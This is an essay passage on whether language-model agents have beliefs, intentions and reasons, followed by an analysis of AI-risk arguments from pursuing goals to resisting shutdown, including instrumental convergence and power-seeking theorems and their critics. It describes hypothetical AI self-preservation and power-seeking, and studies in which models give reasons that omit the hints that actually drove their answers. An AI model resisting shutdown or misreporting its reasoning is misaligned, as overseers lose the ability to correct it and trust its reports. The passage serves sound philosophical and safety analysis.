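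Attributing a goal to a person is very useful. Suppose a woman finds that her train isn't running and takes a bus, and when the bus breaks down she borrows a bicycle. "She wants to get to work" explains all this and helps us predict what she will do if the bicycle gets a puncture. Someone who insisted on a frame in which she is only a device with a long list of reactions would predict her behavior much less well, unless they had the powers of Dennett's Martians.

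Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, but leave open which principle is defensible. They also call the choice "arbitrary". This is fair if they mean that the data alone don't determine it, but not if they mean that no choice is better than another. Searle's fear that people could count hurricanes as minds whenever they liked would be justified only if no choice were better.

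Good frames can still differ on whether a working thermostat is an agent, since descriptions of its goal and its mechanism are about equally simple and give the same predictions. There is probably no further fact about which description is right. In other cases, the frames give correct answers to different questions. If the owner replaces the heater with a cooler tonight, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is too cold, as one would expect if the thermostat isn't an agent. If the manufacturer starts selling coolers, next year's thermostats will work properly with them, as one would expect if the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

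These choices mostly concern as-if goals. The way the robot at the blocked corridor works determines whether it has an internal map that shows the charger and whether that map helps to steer it, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a map. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering neural networks could eventually identify their goals more reliably than watching their behaviour, but that such methods were still at an early stage. Someone who thinks that an agent in the thick sense needs represented goals can therefore agree with Abel and colleagues about the broken thermostat and still expect to learn something by looking inside a system.

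## Do language-model agents have intentions and act for reasons?

Suppose Nadia asks a language-model agent to get her from Lille to a meeting in Lyon by two o'clock on Thursday for no more than €120. The agent searches the timetables and finds a direct train for €140, a train with a change in Paris for €95, and an overnight bus for €40. It saves a note, "take the 8:10 via Paris", and starts to book. It finds that the 8:10 has sold out, so it books the 9:10, also via Paris, for €105. Then it writes to Nadia, "I chose this option because it was the cheapest way to get you there on time."

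This is an agent in the thin sense, and because it compared the results of its options, it is also a planning agent. The thick accounts require more. Under the standard theory of action, states that work as beliefs and desires must cause the booking. Under Bratman's account, the system must have settled on the Paris train and let that decision guide what it did next. For Anscombe, it matters whether the message gives the reason the system acted on. Researchers have tested parts of all three accounts, mostly on simpler tasks than booking a train.

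### Does the agent believe anything about the trains?

The agent's notes include the 8:10's departure time and price, and they affect what the agent does. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini think this is much of what it takes for the agent to have beliefs. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, the two don't rely on any single theory of mind. Some philosophers hold that beliefs are sentences in a "language of thought", and an agent like Nadia's has such sentences, in English. Others hold that a believer is whatever people can best interpret as rational, and the agent seems to meet that standard too.

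A note can't be a belief by itself, though. Nadia doesn't give her fridge a belief about trains by sticking "8:10 via Paris" on it. If an agent that stores the same note does have a belief, that must be because of what its language model does with the note, so the dispute is mostly about the model.

Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi told the Montreal symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Hattiangadi described them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns found in text. People naturally interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, but on this view a model can behave like an agent without having any of the capacities that make agency possible. Hattiangadi also questioned the assumption that agency comes automatically with greater intelligence.

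In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) answers a similar objection, that a model is only a "stochastic parrot", with an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training may reward a model only for predicting text, but accurate beliefs could help it do that. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore call it "largely an empirical matter" whether models have beliefs. This is a good argument, because natural selection favoured animals only for leaving more offspring, and some of those animals ended up with beliefs. Similarly, the fact that training rewarded a model for reproducing patterns in text doesn't settle what developed inside it.

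List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models represent places and dates consistently even when the prompt is reworded, and that individual neurons track coordinates. Such a model may well contain something that stands for the position of Paris between Lille and Lyon. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* summarises a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must "in effect" have an accurate predictive model of its environment, however its makers built it.

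The words "in effect" leave room for doubt, because a system could contain all the information in a timetable without storing it in a form that works like a belief. Dung adopts a stricter standard from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its goals to combine with different goals, and it must have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and their properties. The system must also revise the information in the light of new evidence. If Nadia's agent has recorded that the 9:10 reaches Lyon at half past one, it should be able to use that fact to tell a colleague when to meet her at the station, and it should drop it on reading about a strike. Current agents can usually do both. Hattiangadi could reply that this is more behaviour, and that nobody should infer beliefs from behaviour alone. But that wouldn't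 show that the agents lack beliefs, and researchers can now examine more than behaviour.

### Do these states cause what it does?

On the standard theory, a belief that plays no part in producing an action is not a reason for which anyone acts. List has a similar requirement, which he calls causal control. A mental state controls an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the system would not perform the action.
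2. With that state, it would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

It is easy to test whether the text an agent reads affects what it does. If someone changes the budget from €120 to €150 and the agent then books the direct train, the budget made a difference. Testing whether a state inside the model has an effect is harder, because researchers have to find that state among the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and then change it.

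The AI company Anthropic did this in a 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it summarises in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In one experiment, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found patterns inside the model that are normally active when it processes text about the condition. When they suppressed these patterns, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder, the other likely diagnosis.

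This bears on the second condition of the standard theory, that the states cause the behaviour, and slightly on the third, that they do so in the right way. The thought of letting go unnerves Davidson's climber so much that his hands go slack without his choosing to loosen them. In the model, the patterns for pre-eclampsia activated patterns for its other symptoms, and those led to the answer, with nothing like the climber's loss of control. But this is one textbook case, which Anthropic's researchers presented as a proof of concept. They said that many other examples were messier, with several rules of thumb operating side by side.

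Causes can also help show what an agent was trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention roughly as follows: a system acts in order to bring about an outcome if a different course of action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Nadia's employer has already bought her a ticket and the agent knows this. If it booked in order to get her to Lyon, it now has no reason to book. If it buys a second ticket, its goal probably wasn't to get her there, and may have been to complete a booking. The test assumes that the system ranks outcomes, so someone who denies that can reject the test's results.

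### Could it have taken the bus?

Causal control is one of List's three conditions for free will. The others are intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, and having alternative possibilities to choose from. List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, but he thinks one could, and that we should decide whether a system has it by asking what best explains its behaviour.

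The second condition looks like the hardest for a computer to meet. If the exact state of the chips determines that the agent will book the train, it seems the agent could not have booked the bus. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. "The agent has three options and a budget of €120" is true of a huge number of exact hardware states, and some of them may lead to the agent booking the bus. So the agent can have alternatives at the level at which people explain its choice, even if it has none at the level of electric currents. List says the same about people and their neurons. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out human choice will reject the argument in both cases, but that objection isn't specific to machines.

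Unlike Dennett, List treats the usefulness of explaining a system as an agent only as evidence that it is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also requires the explanation in terms of choice to be clearly better than any other. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good, and he thinks a chess computer fails too. A system might pass if it were too complex to explain in practice without mentioning beliefs and goals.

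Complexity alone can't justify attributing intentions to a system. Nobody can explain a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, but it doesn't help to say that the storm wants to reach the coast. The case for Nadia's agent is better because its goal helps explain what it does. If we assume it is trying to get her to Lyon by two, we can predict that it will look for another train when the first one sells out. Few people could predict that by studying the billions of numbers in the model.

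List also considers the objection that such systems act only when prompted. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. On his view, it is enough for agency that Nadia's agent makes choices while it is working.

### Does a model plan before it writes?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Anthropic's study of rhyming couplets found evidence against the view that it never looks beyond the next one. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that the researchers found the model preparing candidate rhymes at the break between the two lines, before it had written any of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point and replaced it with another word, the model wrote a different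 line that led up to the new word.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) argue that two kinds of evidence are needed to show that a model plans a rhyme. The model must represent the rhyme by the end of the first line, and that representation must then influence the words before the rhyme, just as a plan to change trains in Paris affects which ticket one buys in Lille. They found evidence of planning in 23 models that anyone can download, which range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

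Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked the narrower question of whether models use what they represent at the line break. They used 1,200 couplets, including one that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They first trained a probe, a simple program, to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the probe did much better there than one token later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

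Then they took the internal state at the line break of a couplet with a different rhyme, put it into the "fright" poem at the same point, and checked whether the second line's rhyme changed to match.

| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does swapping the state there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Hardly ever |
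| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Hardly ever |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, and the margin of error runs from 48% to 78%. But the contrast between the models is clear. Qwen and Llama have the information at the line break but don't use it, and continue to rely on the word "fright" instead. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five "attention heads", which carry information from one part of a text to another.

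This matters for claims about represented goals, because a represented goal has to help cause behaviour. A researcher who used only the probe would have concluded that all three models had a represented goal at the line break, and would have been wrong about two of them. Qwen and Llama could still be able to plan, since a model that can attend directly to "fright" when producing later words may not need a second copy of that information at the line break.

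Gemma's state at the line break does one thing Bratman expects of an intention, since it is in place early and guides what follows. But it is more like having a word ready than having decided how to spend Saturday. It lasts for about eight tokens, and nobody has shown that it rules out competing options, as Ruth's plan did when she dismissed the lift to her chess tournament.

### Does the agent keep to its plan?

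In Nadia's case, the plan is mostly in the notes. After saving "take the 8:10 via Paris", the agent stopped comparing trains with buses, and when the 8:10 sold out, it looked for the next train on the same route. The saved plan did much of what Bratman says an intention does, but it is unclear how well it would last over a longer task. *Position* (2025) argues that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, because these systems lack the continuity, persistence and consistency that agency seems to need.

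*Technical Report* (2025) measured one form of this weakness, called goal drift. It gave agents a goal in their instructions, then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals. In the hardest test, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the models drifted to some extent, and more so as the text grew longer and they became more inclined to continue whatever pattern it contained. An agent that had just compared forty buses for another traveller might keep looking at buses for Nadia, although she never asked for one.

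These results bear on Bratman's requirement that intentions be stable. Drift is evidence that the agent's commitment is weak, but it doesn't show that the agent never had one. For example, someone who sits down to book a train but spends the evening reading about castles still intended to book a train. A hundred thousand tokens is also far more than Nadia's task should take, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

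An agent's past may matter for another reason. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe an agent as something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A cat that has developed a taste for pushing glasses will probably do it again. They argue that an agent's actions and goals must always depend partly on what that individual has learned and done, and that language models weren't agents by this standard. They thought that adding a lasting memory and outside tools might change that. If Nadia's agent starts every job with a blank memory, it fits this account poorly. It would fit better if it remembered that she missed a tight connection last month and so left more time in Paris.

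### Are the reasons it gives the ones that moved it?

The agent told Nadia that it had chosen the cheapest way to get there on time, but the overnight bus was cheaper, at €40, and would also have got her there on time. Perhaps the agent ruled out a night on a bus and didn't mention it, or perhaps the travel advice in its training data favours trains. Like Davidson's woman who poisons Charles, the agent may be wrong about which reason it acted on.

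In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. According to the study, the model learned to do sums and to explain them by separate processes, and its explanations imitate the ones that people write. This counts less than it may seem to against the idea that models act for reasons, because a method of adding isn't a reason for acting, and people, who do act for reasons, can't describe how they recognise a face either.

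Experiments with misleading prompts come closer to testing whether models act for reasons. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

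Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They added hints to the questions and measured how often the models mentioned a hint when they used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

These findings suggest that asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable way to learn them, but they tell us less about whether it has any. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, explained their choice by its quality, and denied that position had affected it. Hardly anyone concludes from this that shoppers never act for reasons, and on the standard theory an agent can be mistaken about its reason and still have one. The findings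 about models count more heavily against intentional action in Anscombe's sense, because she thought that people normally know what they are doing, and why, without inferring it from evidence. A model that is wrong about its reasons this often doesn't seem to have that kind of knowledge.

The timing of an agent's written reasons also matters. The agent wrote the message to Nadia after the booking, so the message had no effect on it. It wrote the note about the 8:10 before the booking, and the model read that note when deciding what to do next. If someone had changed the note to "take the bus", the agent might well have taken the bus. Reasoning that an agent writes before acting can be one cause of the action, even if it omits others.

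### Does it want Nadia to reach Lyon?

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. Nadia's agent does something like this when it compares arrival times, though largely in words. Butlin later applied his ideas to language-model agents, as slides from Sorbonne Université describe. The test is whether a system learns to do things because they lead to its goals. A basic chatbot is a borderline case. Agents that store and review memories pass, and the clearest case is Reflexion, a design that evaluates its own attempts in order to do better next time.

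Butlin doesn't think that such agents have desires, at least not yet. He uses an example from Warren Quinn, a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. He just has a state that, together with his beliefs, makes him turn on radios. Butlin agrees with Quinn that this isn't enough to give the man a reason, so a state can drive behaviour towards a goal without being a real desire. He adds two conditions:

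- **Practical reasoning:** the process that selects actions must have the job of finding ones that serve the goal, and predicting what a person would write next is a different job.
- **Coherence:** the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two incompatible ambitions.

Developers now train many models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The second is still a problem for Nadia's agent. Its goal of getting her to Lyon came with her request and will disappear when the job is finished, and it never has to fit with anything else the agent wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the goal, unlike an addict's craving, is already connected to the agent's reasoning about how to achieve it. That is true, but the man with the radios could also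 reason carefully about where to find the switch.

Dung offers a way to describe the agent without first settling whether it has desires. His account scores a system on five dimensions. For Nadia's agent, the results might look like this:

| Dimension | What it measures | Nadia's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain outcomes despite obstacles | Clearly present, since it found another train |
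| Autonomy | Starting by itself and relying on what it has learned | Mixed, since it waits for a request but was taught mostly by data |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | High if it can pay, low if Nadia has to confirm |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Present, over a few steps |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its reasons | Disputed |

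On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts things by itself but can't plan a trip to Lyon, so neither the cat nor the booking agent has more agency than the other. Dung also suggests testing the first dimension with an experiment from animal psychology. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing and see whether the rat keeps pressing. An equivalent test would be to tell the agent halfway through the booking that the meeting has moved online. If it stops, it was responding to the value of the outcome and not just following a routine.

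The evidence about stated reasons is relevant to the last row, on whether the agent can reflect on its reasons. The agent can write "the budget rules out the direct train, but is the budget firm?" and then ask Nadia. This counts as reflecting on its reasons only if the reasons it writes about are the ones that produced its behavior, and in the experiments with hints they often weren't.

None of these accounts requires consciousness. List treats free will and consciousness as separate, and Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out so that people can study agency without first settling disputes about it. Davidson's and Bratman's theories of action don't mention it as a condition either. Some theories of the mind, however, tie beliefs and desires to consciousness. John Searle held that a state can be a genuine belief or desire only if it could in principle become conscious, and some philosophers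 think that a state can't be about anything without some link to experience. On these views, no experiment described so far could show that Nadia's agent has beliefs.

### Is the model playing a character?

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. Because the model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, it can produce the words of almost any character, and in Nadia's case it produces those of a helpful travel agent. On their view, the travel agent intends to get her to Lyon in roughly the sense that Hamlet intends to avenge his father, but the model itself has no intentions.

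Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model continues a text better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it, including what that person believes and wants. Andreas claims that models do represent these things, and that the representations guide the text as a writer's intentions do.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated their view with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may play a character who claims to have thought of an object when none has been chosen. If the user asks for the answer and then has the program generate its reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

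Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have since given a reason to treat agents differently from characters. They propose that something lacks mental states of its own if the explanation of everything it does depends on someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does. Hamlet fails this test because he stabs Polonius only because Shakespeare wanted him to, and a puppet fails because of the puppeteer. Nadia's agent passes because no programmer had a view on whether it should take the 9:10.

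A supporter of the role-play view could answer that the model is the author. But an author has beliefs and desires about what the characters will do. If the model has these too, then something in the system has a mind, and if it doesn't, the argument that ruled out Hamlet no longer applies to the travel agent. The supporter would do better to say that the model is unlike both authors and characters, and that talk of its intentions is only a convenient way to predict what it will write. That brings the view close to Hattiangadi's.

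The twenty-questions example also suggests how to test the view in particular cases. If the model hasn't settled on an object, nothing inside it fixes the answer, and the character's claim to have one in mind is false. When Claude had "rabbit" ready at the line break, that internal state fixed how the line would end, and changing it changed the line. Nadia's agent fixed its choice in a saved note. If someone reran it from that point a hundred times and it headed for Paris nearly every time, the plan would be a real feature of the system and not just something the travel-agent character said, whether or not the model was playing a part.

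## Do arguments for AI risk slide from pursuing a goal to wanting and resisting?

Nobody expects an agent that books trains to object when its owner closes the laptop. According to a well-known argument, a more capable agent would object, almost whatever its goal was. Popular versions of the argument often mention a desire to live. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The writers who developed the argument claimed less than this. It can be set out in six steps:

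1. The system is an agent.
2. It has a goal.
3. It chooses the actions that best serve its goal.
4. It can't serve its goal once someone has switched it off.
5. So it wants to stay on.
6. So it will resist being switched off.

Each step has more than one reading. The table gives the least demanding reading that still lets the argument reach its conclusion.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent | The thin sense: the system takes in information and acts |
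| 2. Goal | An as-if goal |
| 3. Choosing | A planning agent with a represented goal |
| 4. Switching off | A goal that lies in the future and depends on the system's staying on |
| 5. Wanting | A ranking that puts staying on above shutting down, as a means to the goal |
| 6. Resisting | A model that includes the switch, some way of interfering, and no other goal that outweighs this one |

A thermostat passes the first two steps, since keeping the room warm is its as-if goal. It fails the third because it doesn't compare options, and it doesn't resist being taken off the wall. A chess engine passes the third step too, but its model contains only chess positions, so it can't represent being unplugged and does nothing to prevent it.

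The argument can therefore go wrong in two places. Between steps 2 and 3, someone may show that a goal fits a system's behaviour and then assume that the system plans. At step 5, someone may take "wants" to mean a felt desire or a fear of death. The second mistake makes the argument more frightening, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a planning agent predicts that a shutdown will leave its goal unmet, and it can prevent the shutdown, step 6 can follow without step 5.

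### What the main authors say they mean

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, in print 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which need not involve feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk he later published, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His example was a chess-playing robot that will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off.

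This definition already includes step 3, so Omohundro's argument is about planning agents. But *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) goes too far by extending the argument to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. Its one-sentence version is that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, you *should* try to stay on. This describes what would serve the goal, but it predicts what a system *will* do only if the system can work out what would serve its goal and act on the answer, which a bacterium can't do.

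Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined his terms more carefully. By "intelligence" he meant roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One example is self-preservation, since an agent that placed no final value on its own survival could still have a reason to survive if doing so would let it advance its goal later.

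Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, he wrote, but they do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of many of their other aims. He also allowed that an AI system might pursue goals without anything that works like a human belief or desire. Software that can copy itself, he added, might have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some copy still had the same goal.

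*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word "want" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their sense, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They leave open whether it has human-style desires or feelings, and another page of the site, *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, answers "Probably not."

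This kind of wanting comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, treats a thermostat as one of the simplest devices with "wantlike" behaviour, but adds that it can't plan or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever. The same page describes a wasp, studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, that would leave a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspected the inside. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches forty times, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp in another colony learned after two or three attempts to take the cricket straight in. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the second wasp behaves more as though she wants the cricket in the burrow.

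The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In Fortnow's reading, they first say only that people can reason about AI as though it had desires, but in later chapters they treat it as having preferences and acting in its own interest. Fortnow thinks this replaces mechanism with metaphor. He writes that goal-directed behaviour comes from a system's training and isn't evidence of "independent agency".

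The change of wording matters only if the later chapters rely on more than the original definition, and they may not need to. The definition includes anticipating obstacles, and an off switch can be an obstacle to finishing a goal. Once a system wants things in this sense, resisting shutdown is a small further step. A goal that came from training could lead to the same resistance as any other goal.

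But this makes the argument depend almost entirely on another claim, that AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wantlike behaviour helps a system succeed, much as a map helps the robot that meets a blocked corridor. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to get around obstacles within a task, but a weaker reason to expect them to oppose someone who cancels it. A taxi driver who knows every back street, for example, may still stop when the passenger asks to get out.

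### Can a theorem supply the goal?

Some people have hoped to show mathematically that intelligence leads to goals. A coherence theorem shows that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro appealed to such a theorem in his talk. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, spending time and petrol without getting anywhere she likes better. The argument is that a highly capable AI would notice and remove this sort of waste, which would make it an expected-utility maximiser and therefore a relentless pursuer of goals.

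Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the last part doesn't follow. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches at random. One can define a utility function over its whole history:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is the next action. If the robot twitches ten times, it scores 10, and no other behaviour could score more. It therefore maximises utility perfectly, although it isn't trying to get anything, and it won't stop anyone from switching it off. The same trick works for any behaviour at all, because the function simply records what the system does. (It is a relative of the earlier point that behaviour never fixes a single goal.)

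The trick works because the utility function covers whole histories. The traveller's circular drive would be a waste if her utility depended only on which city she was in, but not if she values the drive itself. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she began with less money, but she got the holiday she wanted. The theorems don't determine which kind of thing an agent must care about, so reaching step 6 requires a separate reason to think that the agent cares about future states of the world.

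Shah thought people would probably build AI systems with goals, but he argued that this prediction depends on facts about the builders and their methods. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described one such connection. In her example, two couples are sitting in cars parked in their driveways. The first couple are happy to sit there. The second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it. Grace argues that an AI system can likewise have conflicts among its internal preferences, even if some utility function would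 fit its behaviour.

In another of her examples, a software assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it had for $5. An onlooker could say that the assistant likes agreeing with sales staff, but if it prefers to save its owner money, both it and whoever built it have a reason to correct its behavior. Grace expects such corrections to make systems less wasteful and usually more goal-directed, but rarely to make them value an exact series of twitches.

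This is a good answer to the view that Shah's robot makes coherence irrelevant, but it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and people have been inconsistent for a very long time despite it. A second reply is that developers often reward a system for results, and a system that goes round in circles will score badly, so training should remove that behaviour. This may well be true, and it gives the argument what Shah said it would need, which is a reason based on how people train AI to expect agents that care about outcomes.

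### Three outcomes against one

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) instead asked what the best policy would usually be if one knew the environment but not the reward. They didn't try to prove that a system has a goal. Their results also don't assume the human-like instincts that critics said believers in AI risk were reading into machines.

A small case shows the idea. A household robot finishes its work at six o'clock. It can enter a cupboard and shut down for good, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the library or the garden. Only the place where it ends up matters. Chance gives each of the four endings a value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best:

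*P*(shutting down is best) = 1/4

*P*(staying on leads to the best ending) = 3/4

If a robot that stays on had *n* endings available, the second probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1). For ninety-nine endings, it would be 99 in 100.

Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible rewards. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of shutting down is 1/2. The average value of the best of the three rooms is 3/4, so the robot has more power if it stays on. In this technical sense, the robot seeks power by staying on, even if it only goes to the library.

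Turner and colleagues' main results don't require independent draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. In 6 of them the cupboard gets the 10, and in the other 18 one of the rooms does. So for any assignment that makes shutting down best, most rearrangements of the same values make staying on best. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. They prove that most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

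The three-in-four result depends on the robot's ability to look ahead and choose its room. Suppose that staying on first takes the robot into a corridor, and the robot counts only the reward of the next place it enters. It then compares one value for the cupboard with one for the corridor, and each is equally likely to be higher, so staying on has no advantage. The advantage also disappears if the robot can't choose its room. If somebody else picks the room at random and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on has the higher expected value only half the time.

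### From the best policy to an actual robot

An optimal policy is one that would earn the most reward, whether or not any robot follows it. Training may produce a different policy. Suppose the household robot has practised for months in a house where everybody expected it to be in the cupboard at six. It may have learned to go there when the clock strikes, without ever having tried staying on. It would then go to the cupboard even if the garden would earn it more reward.

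Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. In a later version of the paper, they add a footnote saying that the results assume the reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals. That assumption is roughly true of a program rewarded only for winning at chess, but it isn't always true elsewhere. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and needn't become what the system pursues. On that view, a robot won't seize the button that delivers its reward unless training has strengthened computations about getting the button.

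In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to decision-makers that aren't optimal, including ones that learn and ones that choose at random. If the household robot picks one of the four endings by rolling a four-sided die, it stays on three times in four. That matches the figure for the optimal policy, even though choosing at random involves no desire to survive.

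The counting also treats every arrangement of values alike, but designers favor some over others. Someone who wants the robot in the cupboard at six will try to put the 10 there. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is a reasonable worry about complicated tasks, but it concerns designers' skill, which counting arrangements can't measure.

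The example also contains no resistance, since the robot chooses between a cupboard and three rooms and nobody is trying to push it into the cupboard. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents which maximise average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. To derive that mathematically, the model would have to include the people, the robot's means of stopping them, and what the robot would lose by stopping them.

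### Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found that such an agent leans towards keeping its present desires, having more choices later, and leaving less to luck. It leans away from luck because the value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results. Averages tend to fall in the middle, so a gamble is seldom the best of a long list of options.

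The household robot shows the second tendency, so Gallow and Turner agree on that point. But Gallow found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

David Thorstad objects, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that the theorems don't show AI would cause a catastrophe. For humanity to lose control, AI systems would have to seek a great deal of power at other people's expense, not just find power useful. The robot in the library keeps its options open without taking anything from anybody. Turner and colleagues themselves say that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

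A defender can answer that the argument doesn't have to rest on the theorems alone. They show that a preference for staying switched on needn't come from evolution or emotion, which was one of the points in dispute. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but most of the work of predicting what a real system will do remains to be done.

### A version without wanting

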